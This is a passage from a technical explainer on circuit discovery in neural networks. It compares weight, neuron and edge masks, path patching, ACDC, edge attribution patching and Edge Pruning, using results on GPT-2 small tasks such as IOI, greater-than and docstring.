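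Theory suggests that single-weight masks are better at this than neuron masks. In a shallow random network, a neuron mask can only select neurons with their random input weights unchanged. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) shows that this is equivalent to learning with random features, a well-known and limited method. A weight mask can also select which inputs each neuron receives, creating neurons that were not in the original network. The paper proves that weight masks are therefore strictly more powerful.

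Cao and colleagues tested random models only with neuron masks, and compared all nine mask sizes only on trained BERT. Their controls therefore do not show how well 42 million single-weight masks could parse with a random encoder. Neuron masks passed the random-model test, but finer masks need to be tested separately.

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, did run this control for weight masks. They studied small recurrent networks that compare two handwritten digits, and used masks that keep 5% of the weights to see which half of the network handles which digit. They report that the masks performed substantially better on trained networks than on random ones. This is evidence that the masks relied on what those networks had learned, but how much ability a mask can create by itself depends on the network and the task, so the result does not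 answer the question for BERT.

### The case for masking single weights

Using such small units despite this risk requires a good reason. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argue in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that larger units can hide whether two computations are separate. They point out that a neuron can act as a mere wire, so two computations may use different weights but send their results through the same neuron. A neuron mask would count that neuron as shared, and only a weight mask would show that the computations use different weights.

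They wanted to know whether networks divide into modules, with different weights for different functions and the same weights wherever a function recurs. They trained a network on a whole task, froze it, and then trained a mask on one part of the task at a time. They rounded every mask to 0 or 1 at each training step because fractional masks could rescale weights and so change what the network computes. To train through the rounding, they computed the gradient as if they had not rounded, which made it somewhat biased.

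In the first experiment, a network added or multiplied two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input specifying the operation. The masks for the two operations overlapped most in the first and last layers and less in the middle layers. With only its addition weights left, a feedforward network mostly added even when the input specified multiplication. But the separation was incomplete, since accuracy on multiplication fell from 100% to 69% when Csordás and colleagues removed the addition weights.

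The second experiment gave the network two pairs of numbers and asked for both sums. Since the operation is identical, one set of hidden weights could serve both pairs. The masks hardly overlapped. To confirm this, Csordás and colleagues removed every weight in the mask for the first pair:

| Network | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, intact | 100% | 100% |
| Feedforward, first pair's weights removed | 20% | 94% |
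| Recurrent (LSTM), first pair's weights removed | 2% | 100% |

The networks had learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends mainly on whether two tasks use the same inputs and outputs, and much less on whether they require the same computation. They reason that reusing a module requires bringing data to it from different places in the same format, which is hard for ordinary networks to learn.

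Overlap between masks is easy to misread, and Csordás and colleagues avoid relying on it where they can. Two tasks that share an input layer will share some weights simply because of that, and nobody knows how much sharing to expect in a good solution. If the penalty is too weak, the masks keep unnecessary weights, which inflates the overlap. Tasks also share more weights in small networks, where fewer are available. Removing one task's weights and testing the other task is more informative, because if the network still performs well on the other task, that task did not depend on the removed weights.

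They also checked that the masks could detect sharing. They copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, which made the pairs indistinguishable to the hidden layers, and the masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers. In image classifiers, two masks trained separately for the same pair of classes overlapped by 93%, measured as the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one.

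Csordás and colleagues also checked whether their masks had built a new skill instead of finding an existing one. They masked about half of a network's layers and left the others whole. If a mask had built a new algorithm, the masked layers should no longer work with the untouched ones. Accuracy fell only a little in nearly every case. The exception was a large feedforward network on the double addition task, which they suspect combines several redundant routes to the answer. They also argue that masks are less likely to build skills here than in random networks, because each mask was trained on part of a task the network already did almost perfectly, so keeping the existing solution is the easiest way to score well. BERT, by contrast, had no such solution for tagging or parsing until a classification head was attached.

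Another result suggests redundancy even where the masks look clean. When Csordás and colleagues removed one pair's weights from the hidden layers but left the first and last layers intact, accuracy was around 90% on that pair as well as the other. As with the OR gate described earlier, something outside the mask could evidently do the same job as the removed weights. Csordás and colleagues do not know why this happens.

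They then turned to SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They trained the network on all kinds of command, then trained a mask on a subset in which "jump" appears only on its own. The masked network did much worse on combinations with "jump", and the mask had removed almost half of the final-layer weights that produce the jump action. Weights for general rules would have survived, because the other verbs need them, so the network seems to have had separate weights for combinations with "jump".

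In all of these experiments, the masks showed whether two functions use the same weights, and sometimes in which layers, but not how the network adds numbers.

### A subnetwork that does better than its model

Researchers still use subnetwork probing to study the question that SCAN raises. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch to translate English into Japanese. In its training sentences, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". They tested whether the model could handle these phrases elsewhere, such as after an indirect object in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat". A second model turned the same kinds of sentences into logical formulas.

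Kumon and Yanaka describe a mask for each weight. They trained the masks on one part of the new sentences and tested on another part. The figures are percentages of exactly correct outputs, averaged over three runs:

| Task and new position of the phrase | Full model | Subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, indirect object | 47.0 | 91.4 |
| Translation, subject | 0.0 | 57.0 |
| Logical formulas, indirect object | 55.3 | 91.2 |
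| Logical formulas, subject | 0.1 | 12.4 |

On indirect objects, the translation subnetwork still got 99.8% of the familiar kinds of sentence right. The subnetworks were large, keeping roughly 50% to 70% of the weights in most layers.

To see whether the subnetwork used grammar, Kumon and Yanaka erased grammatical information from the model's internal vectors. Erasing all information about phrase boundaries brought accuracy on indirect objects almost to zero. Erasing only the boundaries of phrases that describe indirect objects lowered accuracy much less, although a subnetwork that relied only on grammatical rules should have failed completely. They conclude that the subnetwork relies partly on grammatical rules and partly on some other method.

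It is less certain that the full model already contained this mixture. The masks were trained on examples of the construction that the model had never seen, and each weight had its own mask. Kumon and Yanaka cite Cao and colleagues to argue that masks learn little on their own, but that evidence came from neuron masks, and Kumon and Yanaka report no control with a random network. Some of their results count against the masks having built the skill. The masks did not produce good logical formulas for subjects, even though they were trained on examples of them. In translation, the subnetwork for indirect objects kept improving as the underlying model trained, up to the last of 500 passes through the data, while the full model barely improved on those sentences. The masks therefore depended on something the model was learning, though they may have added to it.

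## From components to connections: the IOI circuit and automated edge search

A mask over heads or weights lists parts without showing how they connect, which is rarely enough to explain a computation. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the connections by hand for the IOI task in GPT-2 small. Researchers still use their circuit to check automated searches.

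The task has a simple solution: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven classes, that do roughly this. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the classes are:

| Class | Heads | Where it writes | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | "went" | Records that the token before was "John" |
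| Duplicate Token | 3 | second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and records its position |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Attends to "went" and so also records where the first "John" was |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | final "to" | Attends to the second "John" and passes on what the heads above recorded there |
| Name Mover | 3 | final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | final "to" | Attends to names and lowers their scores |
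| Backup Name Mover | 8 | final "to" | Takes over when the Name Movers are missing |

The "S" in S-Inhibition stands for the subject, here "John".

Induction heads show that a head's name can be a poor guide to its role in a circuit. They normally continue repeated text. If "Nathan" has appeared earlier as the tokens "N" and "athan", an induction head at a second "N" attends to the token that followed the first "N" and copies it, so the model predicts "athan". In the IOI circuit, the same kind of head attends to "went". The word itself isn't needed for the answer, but its position shows where the first "John" is.

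### Finding which head feeds which input

Suppose an experimenter ablates an S-Inhibition head and the logit difference falls. The head may have been lowering the logit of "John" directly, or it may have been reducing the Name Movers' attention to "John". The experimenter can't tell which from the ablation, because it changes the input to every later component.

Wang and colleagues separated them with a technique they called path patching. To test whether a head h acts directly on a receiver r, such as the query of a Name Mover, they took four steps:

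1. Run the model on the original prompt and store every head's output.
2. Do the same on a prompt with three unrelated names.
3. Run the original prompt again with h's output taken from the second prompt and all other heads frozen. The change can then reach r only through the residual stream and the MLP blocks. Store the value that r would take.
4. Run the original prompt once more with only r set to that value, and let everything after r respond.

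The fall in the logit difference measures how much the connection from h to r matters.

The large effects came from the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers when the receiver was the final output, and from the four S-Inhibition heads when the receiver was the Name Movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues changed all four of those connections at once, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so the S-Inhibition heads work by changing where the Name Movers attend. The same test on the S-Inhibition heads showed that they depend mostly on their values, which carry what the Duplicate Token and Induction heads wrote at the second "John".

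Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to mislead the model. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name too. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of the subject had no such effect. They concede that someone could have thought of this attack without the circuit.

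### Testing a wiring diagram by removing heads

Wang and colleagues had traced connections, but they tested the circuit by ablating nodes, where a node was one head at one token position. When they set every node outside the circuit to its mean, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, or 87% of the original. This test leaves every connection between the remaining nodes intact, including those missing from the diagram.

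Miller and colleagues repeated the test with edge ablation, leaving only the connections in the diagram intact. The scores rose substantially. When they also kept each head only at its specified token positions, the closest match to the original claim, the median was well above 100%. The circuit alone thus favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, probably because it leaves out connections that work against the answer. Miller and colleagues conclude that anyone who specifies a circuit as edges should test it with edge ablation.

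Completeness was a problem at either level. Removing all three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues therefore used a strict test, removing the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model and checking whether the two still performed alike. They performed similarly when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class. But a search for the sets that produced the largest gap found some for which the two differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference.

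### One mask per reader

The difference between masking components and masking connections is easy to write down. Let yⱼ be the output of component j in the present run and yⱼ′ its output on the corrupted prompt. If each component has a mask mⱼ, a later component i receives

xᵢ = Σⱼ [mⱼ yⱼ + (1 − mⱼ) yⱼ′].

The mask mⱼ has no index i, so every reader of j gets the same input from it. Edge masks replace mⱼ with a separate zⱼᵢ for each reader i, as in the formula of Hanna and colleagues. A node mask is the special case in which zⱼᵢ = mⱼ for every reader. *How To Do Patching Fast*, a post on running such experiments efficiently, notes that patching all the edges out of a node is equivalent to patching the node. Edge masks can therefore express every circuit that node masks can, as well as others. For a component with ten readers, the node mask has two settings and the edge masks have 1,024.

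Tying the masks also affects training. By the chain rule, the gradient for mⱼ is the sum of the gradients for its edges:

∂L/∂mⱼ = Σᵢ ∂L/∂zⱼᵢ.

If j helps through one reader and does equal harm through another, the two effects cancel. The same could happen when Cao and colleagues let many weights share one mask.

Masking weights does not solve this, even though weights are much smaller units. Head j's output is yⱼ = Wⱼhⱼ, where hⱼ is what the head has gathered from other positions and Wⱼ is its output matrix. Masking an entry of Wⱼ changes yⱼ for every component that reads it. A similar problem arises on the receiving side. Ignoring normalisation, head i computes its query as W(y₀ + y₁ + …), so masking an entry of W changes how the head reads every earlier component. A weight mask can cut a single connection only in special cases, for example if one component reads coordinates of the residual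 stream that no other component reads. However, weight masks can make cuts inside a component that edge masks cannot, so neither kind of mask is a finer version of the other.

### A worked example

This example has four components, A, B, C and D. A outputs 2 and D outputs 3. B and C can each read both values, and the model's output is the sum of B's and C's outputs. Removing a value sets it to zero.

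In the first model, B doubles A's output and doesn't use D's, while C triples D's output and doesn't use A's. The sum is 4 + 9 = 13. In the second model, B doubles D's output and C triples A's, so the sum is 6 + 6 = 12.

A node search keeps all four components in both models, since removing any one of them changes the sum. In the first model, removing either A or B lowers the sum by 4, and removing either C or D lowers it by 9. In the second, removing any one component lowers it by 6. The search therefore returns the same circuit for both models, consisting of A, B, C and D, although the models compute different things.

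An edge search has four connections to choose from between A, D and their readers. In the first model, it can cut A→C and D→B for free, which leaves A→B and D→C. In the second, A→C and D→B are the two that remain. (The edges from B and C to the output are the same in both.)

Even without removing edges, one might still work out the wiring by removing nodes in pairs. The first model loses 4 when A and B are removed together, no more than when either is removed alone, because they lie on the same route. The second model loses all 12. But this requires extra experiments, and a node mask does not include their results.

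Defining circuits by their edges has become common enough that the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes circuit discovery as selecting a subset of a model's edges.

### Where edges are still too coarse

Edge masks have a similar limitation one level up. Suppose that A and D both feed B, and that B feeds E and F. The task needs the routes A→B→E and D→B→F but not A→B→F. The mask must keep A→B and B→E for the first route, and D→B and B→F for the second. But A→B and B→F make up the unneeded route, so the mask keeps that route too.

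This is because B computes one output per run and sends it to every component that reads from it. Suppose B doubles the sum of its inputs, with A = 2 and D = 3 as before. It outputs 10 if both inputs are open, 4 if only A is, 6 if only D is, and 0 if neither is. The desired circuit needs B to send 4 to E and 6 to F in the same run, which no setting of the edge masks can do.

The remedy is to copy B. One copy reads the real A and a corrupted D and sends its result to E, while the other reads the real D and a corrupted A and sends its result to F. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned this into a general method by copying each component once for every reader, and then copying everything upstream in the same way, until each route from input to output has its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers f₀ and f₁, both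 with skip connections, the output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once per path. Giving each appearance its own name yields

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀,

and the experimenter can now corrupt x₃, the path through both layers, without touching the other three.

They applied the method to induction in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. The textbook account involves one previous-token head in the first layer and, in this model, two induction heads in the second. In this account, the induction heads' queries and values read the current token directly, and their keys read the output of the previous-token head. These paths alone explained 28% of what the two induction heads contribute to the model's predictions. The figure rose to 49% after Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added paths through first-layer heads that attend to the current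 token or, for the keys, to the previous token. The original list of induction heads was correct, but the account left out much of what those heads read.

Larger models have too many paths to mask one by one. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a route can go through any one of 12 heads or skip them, and then go through the MLP block or skip it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 choices per layer and 26¹², or about 10¹⁷, routes through the 12 layers, even before splitting heads into queries, keys and values. Edges are a compromise that keeps the number of units in the tens of thousands. They also suffice for many path experiments. *How To Do Patching Fast* notes that edge patching works whenever all copies of a component would receive the same input.

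An edge mask also doesn't show what a connection carries. The S-Inhibition heads send the Name Movers two signals, the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Wang and colleagues told them apart by replacing the S-Inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from specially built prompts, in which one signal was reversed or random. The logit difference was close to 2.31p + 0.99t, where p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and t is 1 for the original name signal, −1 for a reversed one and 0 for a random name. Position therefore affected the logit difference more than twice as much as the name did, though both signals travel along the same edges.

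### ACDC, one edge at a time

Tracing the IOI connections by hand took many rounds of patching. Conmy and colleagues automated this step with ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It tries removing each edge in turn, without training a mask, and keeps the edge only if removing it does enough damage.

The researcher first chooses the prompts, their corrupted versions, the graph and a threshold τ. ACDC then proceeds as follows:

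1. Start with H, the current circuit, equal to the full graph G.
2. Go to the output node, and afterwards work backwards through the earlier nodes.
3. At each node, take the incoming edges one by one, starting with those from the latest layers. Remove the edge by feeding the node the sender's output on the corrupted prompt.
4. Compare the KL divergence from the full model before and after. If D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
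5. Stop when every node has had its turn.

ACDC can be run on the first model of the worked example with the change in the sum as the score and 1 as the threshold. It starts at the output and keeps the edges from B and C, since removing them changes the sum by 4 and 9 respectively. At C, it keeps D→C and drops A→C, since removing A→C doesn't change the sum. At B, it keeps A→B and drops D→B.

If a node has lost all its outgoing edges, removing its incoming edges has no effect, so ACDC removes them too. ACDC can therefore remove whole components without masking them.

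The threshold applies to each removal separately, so a thousand removals that each raise the divergence by slightly less than τ can add up to a poor circuit. The order of removals also matters, because ACDC runs each test on the circuit that remains. This is why it found only one input of the OR gate described earlier. It can remove the first input it tries, but then it has to keep the other. On the induction task, Conmy and colleagues found that the order in which ACDC visits the heads within a layer affected its results.

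### What ACDC found in GPT-2 small

On the greater-than task, Conmy and colleagues report a circuit of 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had traced by hand, and together they covered all five of that circuit's component types. Part of the circuit runs from the first MLP block through attention heads in the middle layers to the late MLP blocks.

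The hand-made circuit has 262 edges in the form that Conmy and colleagues used, so ACDC found only about a quarter of them. It is unclear whether the other 194 matter. Conmy and colleagues turned the published diagram into edges by connecting every member of one group to every member of the next. They compromised on the query inputs of the middle-layer heads, because including every earlier connection would have more than doubled the circuit. Nobody had tested all these edges individually. The hand-made circuit is also imperfect, scoring 72% on prompts where the full model scores 84%.

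For IOI, a run with threshold τ = 0.0575 kept connections among nine heads, all of them in the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found. It took 8 minutes on one large GPU, with queries, keys and values treated as a single input, but missed the Negative Name Movers. A run with a much lower threshold, τ = 0.00398, kept 443 edges and included these heads, along with several that the hand-made circuit lacks. When Conmy and colleagues had ACDC maximise the logit difference instead of matching the full model, it did not find the negative heads at any threshold, which makes sense because removing them increases that difference. *APP* (2025) lists such omissions as a weakness of automated searches in general.

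The number of edges in a circuit thus depends strongly on how much loss of faithfulness the researcher will accept. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used a different edge search and found that a fine-tuned model needed 4,000 edges to reach 90% faithfulness on IOI and 16,000 to reach 95%. A version trained on adversarial examples needed 1,000 and 2,000 edges to reach the same levels. Comparing circuits by size makes little sense unless they are equally faithful.

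Edge search can also help with a task whose circuit nobody has traced. Mathwin and colleagues ran ACDC on the gendered pronoun task, with separate nodes for the main token positions. For "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't", the resulting graph led from the name to the word "is", and from there to two late heads that supply the pronoun. The eighth MLP block at "is" had more incoming connections than any other node. The model seems to gather the relevant information at "is" before it predicts the pronoun. The researchers then checked that the heads' attention patterns on unaltered runs fit this route.

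### The comparison with node masks and head scores

Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two older methods that work on nodes, the trained mask of Cao and colleagues and the gradient score of Michel and colleagues. They adapted both to use interchange ablation and to cover MLP blocks as well as heads. For each method, they varied the threshold, penalty or number of nodes kept, and measured how well the resulting circuits matched the hand-made ones.

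The measure is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of reference units that a search finds against the share of other units that it wrongly includes. A perfect search scores 1 and random guessing about 0.5. Besides IOI and greater-than, the comparison covered the docstring task, in which a four-layer model without MLP blocks has to name the next argument of a Python function in the function's documentation. These are the results when each method tried to match the full model's output probabilities:

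| Task | Units compared | ACDC | Trained node mask | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | Edges | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| | Nodes | 0.950 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
| Greater-than | Edges | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| | Nodes | 0.890 | 0.827 | 0.642 |
| IOI | Edges | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| | Nodes | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.668 |

The node methods return no edges, so for the edge rows Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two nodes that the search had kept. This accurately describes a node circuit, because all of those edges are open when one tests it, but it is an unfair way to judge whether the search found the right edges. As Miller and colleagues point out, two nodes can both be important while the edge between them does nothing. A node search cannot drop such an edge. In the worked example, the conversion would add A→C and D→B to the first model's circuit and then count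 them as errors.

This handicap is absent from the node rows, and ACDC still leads in all three. Its advantage over the trained mask is similar in size, 0.02 to 0.06 on nodes and about 0.05 on edges, so the conversion does not explain ACDC's lead here. The lead also does not show that edges are the better unit, because ACDC differs from the mask in its search procedure as well as in what it removes.

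Separating the two requires giving all the methods the same units, which Miller and colleagues did by rewriting the trained mask and the gradient score to work on edges. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, all three methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly, provided the reference assumed the same kind of ablation as the search. The test is easy, since the correct circuits have at most 15 edges, but it gives no evidence that ACDC's one-by-one procedure is better in itself.

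The choice of metric made more difference than the choice of unit. When each method optimised the task's own metric instead of the KL divergence, ACDC's result for edges fell from 0.869 to 0.589 on IOI and from 0.853 to 0.461 on greater-than. The trained mask scored 0.707 and 0.812 on the same tasks. The 68-edge greater-than circuit came from a run with the task's metric, so one good circuit does not show that ACDC works well across thresholds. Replacing removed values with zeros also changed the ranking of the methods on some tasks.

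Conmy and colleagues also tested the methods on a network with shuffled weights, where there should be no circuit to find. All the methods did much worse on it than on the trained network. The trained mask still made some progress on the shuffled network, which suggests that it is somewhat more prone than the other methods to finding circuits that don't exist.

### The same heads with different wiring

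The docstring task allows a more direct look at what edges add. Heimersheim and Janiak had traced a circuit of eight heads by hand and proposed how the heads connect, but they had no software for testing individual connections. Conmy and colleagues tested both versions and compared them with three ACDC circuits:

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
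| Eight heads, all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Hand-drawn connections | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC on logit difference, τ = 0.067 | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The 98-edge circuit is closer to the full model than the eight heads with all their connections, and it has 79% fewer edges. Some of that gain comes from the choice of heads, since ACDC could also use heads outside the eight. Even so, a head-level circuit evidently includes many connections that the task does not need and omits some that the task needs.

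The hand-drawn connections do badly, with a negative logit difference, which means that the circuit gives a wrong argument a higher logit than the right one. ACDC's smallest circuit closely resembles the hand-drawn one and fails in the same way. Yet ACDC's 0.982, the highest figure in the previous table, was measured against the hand-drawn circuit. Close agreement with a human's diagram is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is faithful.

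In this task, one head in the second layer does different jobs at two token positions. Heimersheim and Janiak had noticed this because they looked at each position separately. ACDC's graph could not distinguish the two jobs because ACDC pooled the positions to save time.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measures the effect of pooling edge scores across positions. An edge that helps at one position and hurts at another can get a total score near zero. In GPT-2 small on IOI, allowing scores to cancel across positions replaced 17% of the top-ranked 1% of edges, compared with 4% when only the sample of prompts changed. Scoring edges separately at each position produced circuits for the greater-than task that were about as faithful but had far fewer edges, although the full graph they were selected from is much larger.

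### Handling all the edges in one pass

Testing edges singly is slow. Some of ACDC's larger runs on GPT-2 small took hours, and each new threshold needs a new run. *How To Do Patching Fast* avoids the one-by-one loop by rewriting the input of component i as

xᵢ = Σⱼ yⱼ + Σⱼ (1 − zⱼᵢ)(yⱼ′ − yⱼ).

The first sum is the ordinary residual stream. The second is a correction for the closed edges, and a GPU can compute it for all senders at once. One stored run on the corrupted prompt and one run on the clean prompt are then enough to test any combination of edges.

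In this form the masks are ordinary parameters of the model, so a backward pass gives the gradient for every edge together. With all edges open, the gradient estimates how much the score M would change if a given edge were closed:

(yⱼ′ − yⱼ) · ∂M/∂xᵢ.

This is the head score of Michel and colleagues applied to single edges, without the absolute value. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* reports that Syed and colleagues found that ranking edges this way worked better than ACDC. The estimate still treats each edge as if all the others stayed open, so it can undervalue two edges that back each other up. Training the edge masks together by gradient descent lets the value of each edge depend on which others are closed.

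## Training masks on edges in GPT-2 and CodeLlama-13B

In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues introduced Edge Pruning, which trains all the edge masks together. They argue that whole layers and attention heads, which earlier pruning methods removed to make models faster, are usually too coarse for interpreting a computation. Because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, a mask over edges can pick out a much more specific part of the model.

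### A separate input for every reader

Edge Pruning freezes the model's weights and gives each edge from a component j to a later component i a mask zⱼᵢ between 0 and 1. Component i then computes

yᵢ = fᵢ(z₀ᵢ y₀ + (1 − z₀ᵢ) y₀′ + Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) yⱼ′]),

where y₀ is the embedding and the primed values come from running the full model on the corrupted prompt. The sum covers every head and MLP block upstream of i. As in ACDC, a head reads through separate query, key and value nodes, and an MLP block is a single node.

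An ordinary transformer cannot mask individual edges, because it adds each component's output to the residual stream and keeps only the total. If one component outputs 2 and another outputs 5, the stream contains 7, and a later component that should read only one of them cannot recover it. When the masks differ between later components, each needs its own version of the stream, so the model has to keep the earlier outputs separate until the last component has used them. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore replaced the total with a list of all earlier outputs, called a disentangled residual stream. At the input of each node, the program multiplies each output in the list by that node's mask for it and adds up the results.

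The list takes a lot of memory. In GPT-2 small, the ordinary stream holds one vector per token position, while the list holds 157 by the final output, and the corrupted prompt needs a second list of the same length. Node masks don't need these lists because every reader receives the same blend of original and corrupted output, so the model can add that blend to the stream immediately. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* reports that its node masks use 3 to 11 times less GPU memory than earlier methods. It also criticises edge circuits for keeping idle neurons.

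### Steering towards a target size

The masks follow the hard concrete distribution of Louizos and colleagues. Their method puts a fixed price on each open mask, so a researcher cannot know in advance how many will stay open and may have to try several prices. Edge Pruning instead adjusts the price during training. If s is the current sparsity in edges and t is the target, the loss includes the term

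λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

Gradient descent changes the masks to lower the loss, while gradient ascent changes λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it. If the circuit still has too many edges, the target sparsity t exceeds the current sparsity s, and λ₁ grows at every step in proportion to the gap. Raising the sparsity lowers this term at a rate of λ₁ + 2λ₂(t − s), so the gradient toward removing edges keeps growing until the sparsity reaches the target. The λ₁ part also lets the sparsity overshoot the target. Bhaskar and colleagues wanted this because the sparsity could otherwise stay below the target by a constant amount throughout training.

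For GPT-2 small, the target sparsity (the fraction of edges to remove) starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first 2,500 of 3,000 training steps. The actual sparsity usually settles a little below the target. Final targets therefore go as high as 1.1, which keeps training pushing toward higher sparsity even though no circuit can lose more than 100% of its edges. A researcher who needs a circuit of an exact size can adjust the rounding threshold after training.

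### Masks on components as well

At first, Bhaskar and colleagues used only edge masks, but the search had difficulty reaching high sparsity and left too many edges open. They then gave each sender a mask zⱼ of its own, so that the mask acting on an edge became

z̃ⱼᵢ = zⱼᵢ · zⱼ.

Edge Pruning therefore masks both edges and nodes, and an edge survives only if its own mask and its sender's mask are both open. The node masks do not make any new circuits possible, but they make sparse ones easier to find. For a head in the sixth layer of GPT-2 small, closing the node mask removes all 224 outgoing edges at once. Without it, each edge's mask would have to close separately.

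A node mask still receives the sum of the gradients from all its readers, but now each reader's share is multiplied by the mask on its edge:

∂L/∂zⱼ = Σᵢ zⱼᵢ · ∂L/∂z̃ⱼᵢ.

If a head's output helps one downstream component and harms another, the two effects may cancel at first. As the edge mask to the second component closes, the harmful effect disappears from the sum, and training then favors keeping the head's node mask open. A search over nodes alone cannot separate the two effects. Bhaskar and colleagues do not test whether this happens in practice.

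It is not entirely clear how much of the sparsity comes from the node masks. The description of the method applies the sparsity target only to edges, but the GPT-2 settings also include node targets of 0.68 to 0.72. A search that met a node target of 0.7 would remove many edges by removing whole components. If all senders had equally many edges, the edge masks would then need to remove only nine tenths of the remaining edges to reach 97% sparsity.

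### Edge attribution patching

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and with edge attribution patching, the one-pass gradient ranking described earlier. Syed and colleagues introduced edge attribution patching in 2023. It requires no training, and the researcher keeps the edges with the highest scores.

Attribution patching's estimates are rough. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites an R² of about 0.27 for the docstring task, so the scores explain only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects. The paper explains that attribution patching could still outperform ACDC because the order of the edges matters more than their exact scores, and an important edge can rank near the top even if its score is far too high or too low.

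The order can also be wrong, especially when edges can replace each other. Take the OR gate described earlier, 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), with both inputs at 1. The ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so a small change in x or y has no effect and both inputs score 0. Attribution patching may discard them both, and the gate's output then falls from 1 to 0. ACDC keeps one of the two inputs, and trained masks should do the same. The output stays at 1 as long as the two mask values add up to at least 1, and the lowest-penalty way to ensure this is to open one mask fully and shut the other. The resulting circuit is incomplete, like ACDC's, but still produces the correct output.

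### Faithfulness and speed on GPT-2 small

Earlier studies had usually tested a circuit on the examples they used to find it. Bhaskar and colleagues kept the two apart. For IOI, they used prompts from 30 sentence templates, with 200 for training the masks, 200 for validation and 36,084 for testing. They then repeated the search with larger training sets. These are the results at 96.6% edge sparsity on one H100 GPU:

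| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 400 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.66 | 43 s | 3.78 | 3.4 h |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 h | 0.88 | 11.3 h | not run | |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 min | 0.22 | 49 min | 0.20 | 51 min |

If the full model gave the right name a probability of 100%, a circuit with a divergence of 0.25 would give it 78%. A circuit with a divergence of 0.92 would give it 40%, and one with 3.47 would give it 3%.

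Edge Pruning takes about as long with 100,000 examples as with 200 because it always trains for 3,000 steps of 32 examples. That is about 480 passes over the small set and just under one pass over the large one. The other two methods slow down as the data grow. Attribution patching is by far the fastest with a few hundred examples, but extra data do not make its circuits more faithful.

An Edge Pruning circuit with 98.8% sparsity was about as faithful on IOI as an ACDC circuit with 96.8% sparsity, and had a similar logit difference. The ACDC circuit had over 2.65 times as many edges, roughly 1,050 against 400 in GPT-2 small. At higher sparsities, ACDC's divergence rose above 0.69, the value for a coin toss between the two names. Edge Pruning was also clearly more faithful on greater-than. On gendered pronouns and a single-template version of IOI, it did about as well as the other methods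 at low sparsity and slightly better at high sparsity. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that these two tasks are simple enough for a greedy search or a linear estimate to work well.

All three methods search over edges, so Edge Pruning's lead comes from how it searches and is not evidence that edges are a better unit than components. Bhaskar and colleagues left out node masks because, they said, Conmy and colleagues had found that these perform much worse than ACDC. But that earlier comparison measured overlap with hand-made circuits, not faithfulness, and the gap was small when each method tried to match the full model's output. These experiments do not test the claim that component masks are too coarse, though it may well be right.

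Edge Pruning's circuits were considerably more faithful than ACDC's on both IOI and greater-than. Comparing only their overlap with hand-made circuits would have hidden most of this advantage. If a component counts as found when at least one of its edges survives, Edge Pruning matches the hand-made circuit slightly better than ACDC on IOI and slightly worse on greater-than.

Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether individual edges matter as much to the circuit as to the full model. They took one circuit per task, removed each of its edges first from the model and then from the circuit, and compared the damage. When removing an edge hurt the model, it also hurt the circuit, almost in proportion. Removing some other edges had no effect on the model but damaged the circuit somewhat, perhaps because the model has backups that the circuit lacks. They recommend checking anything learned from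 a circuit on the full model.

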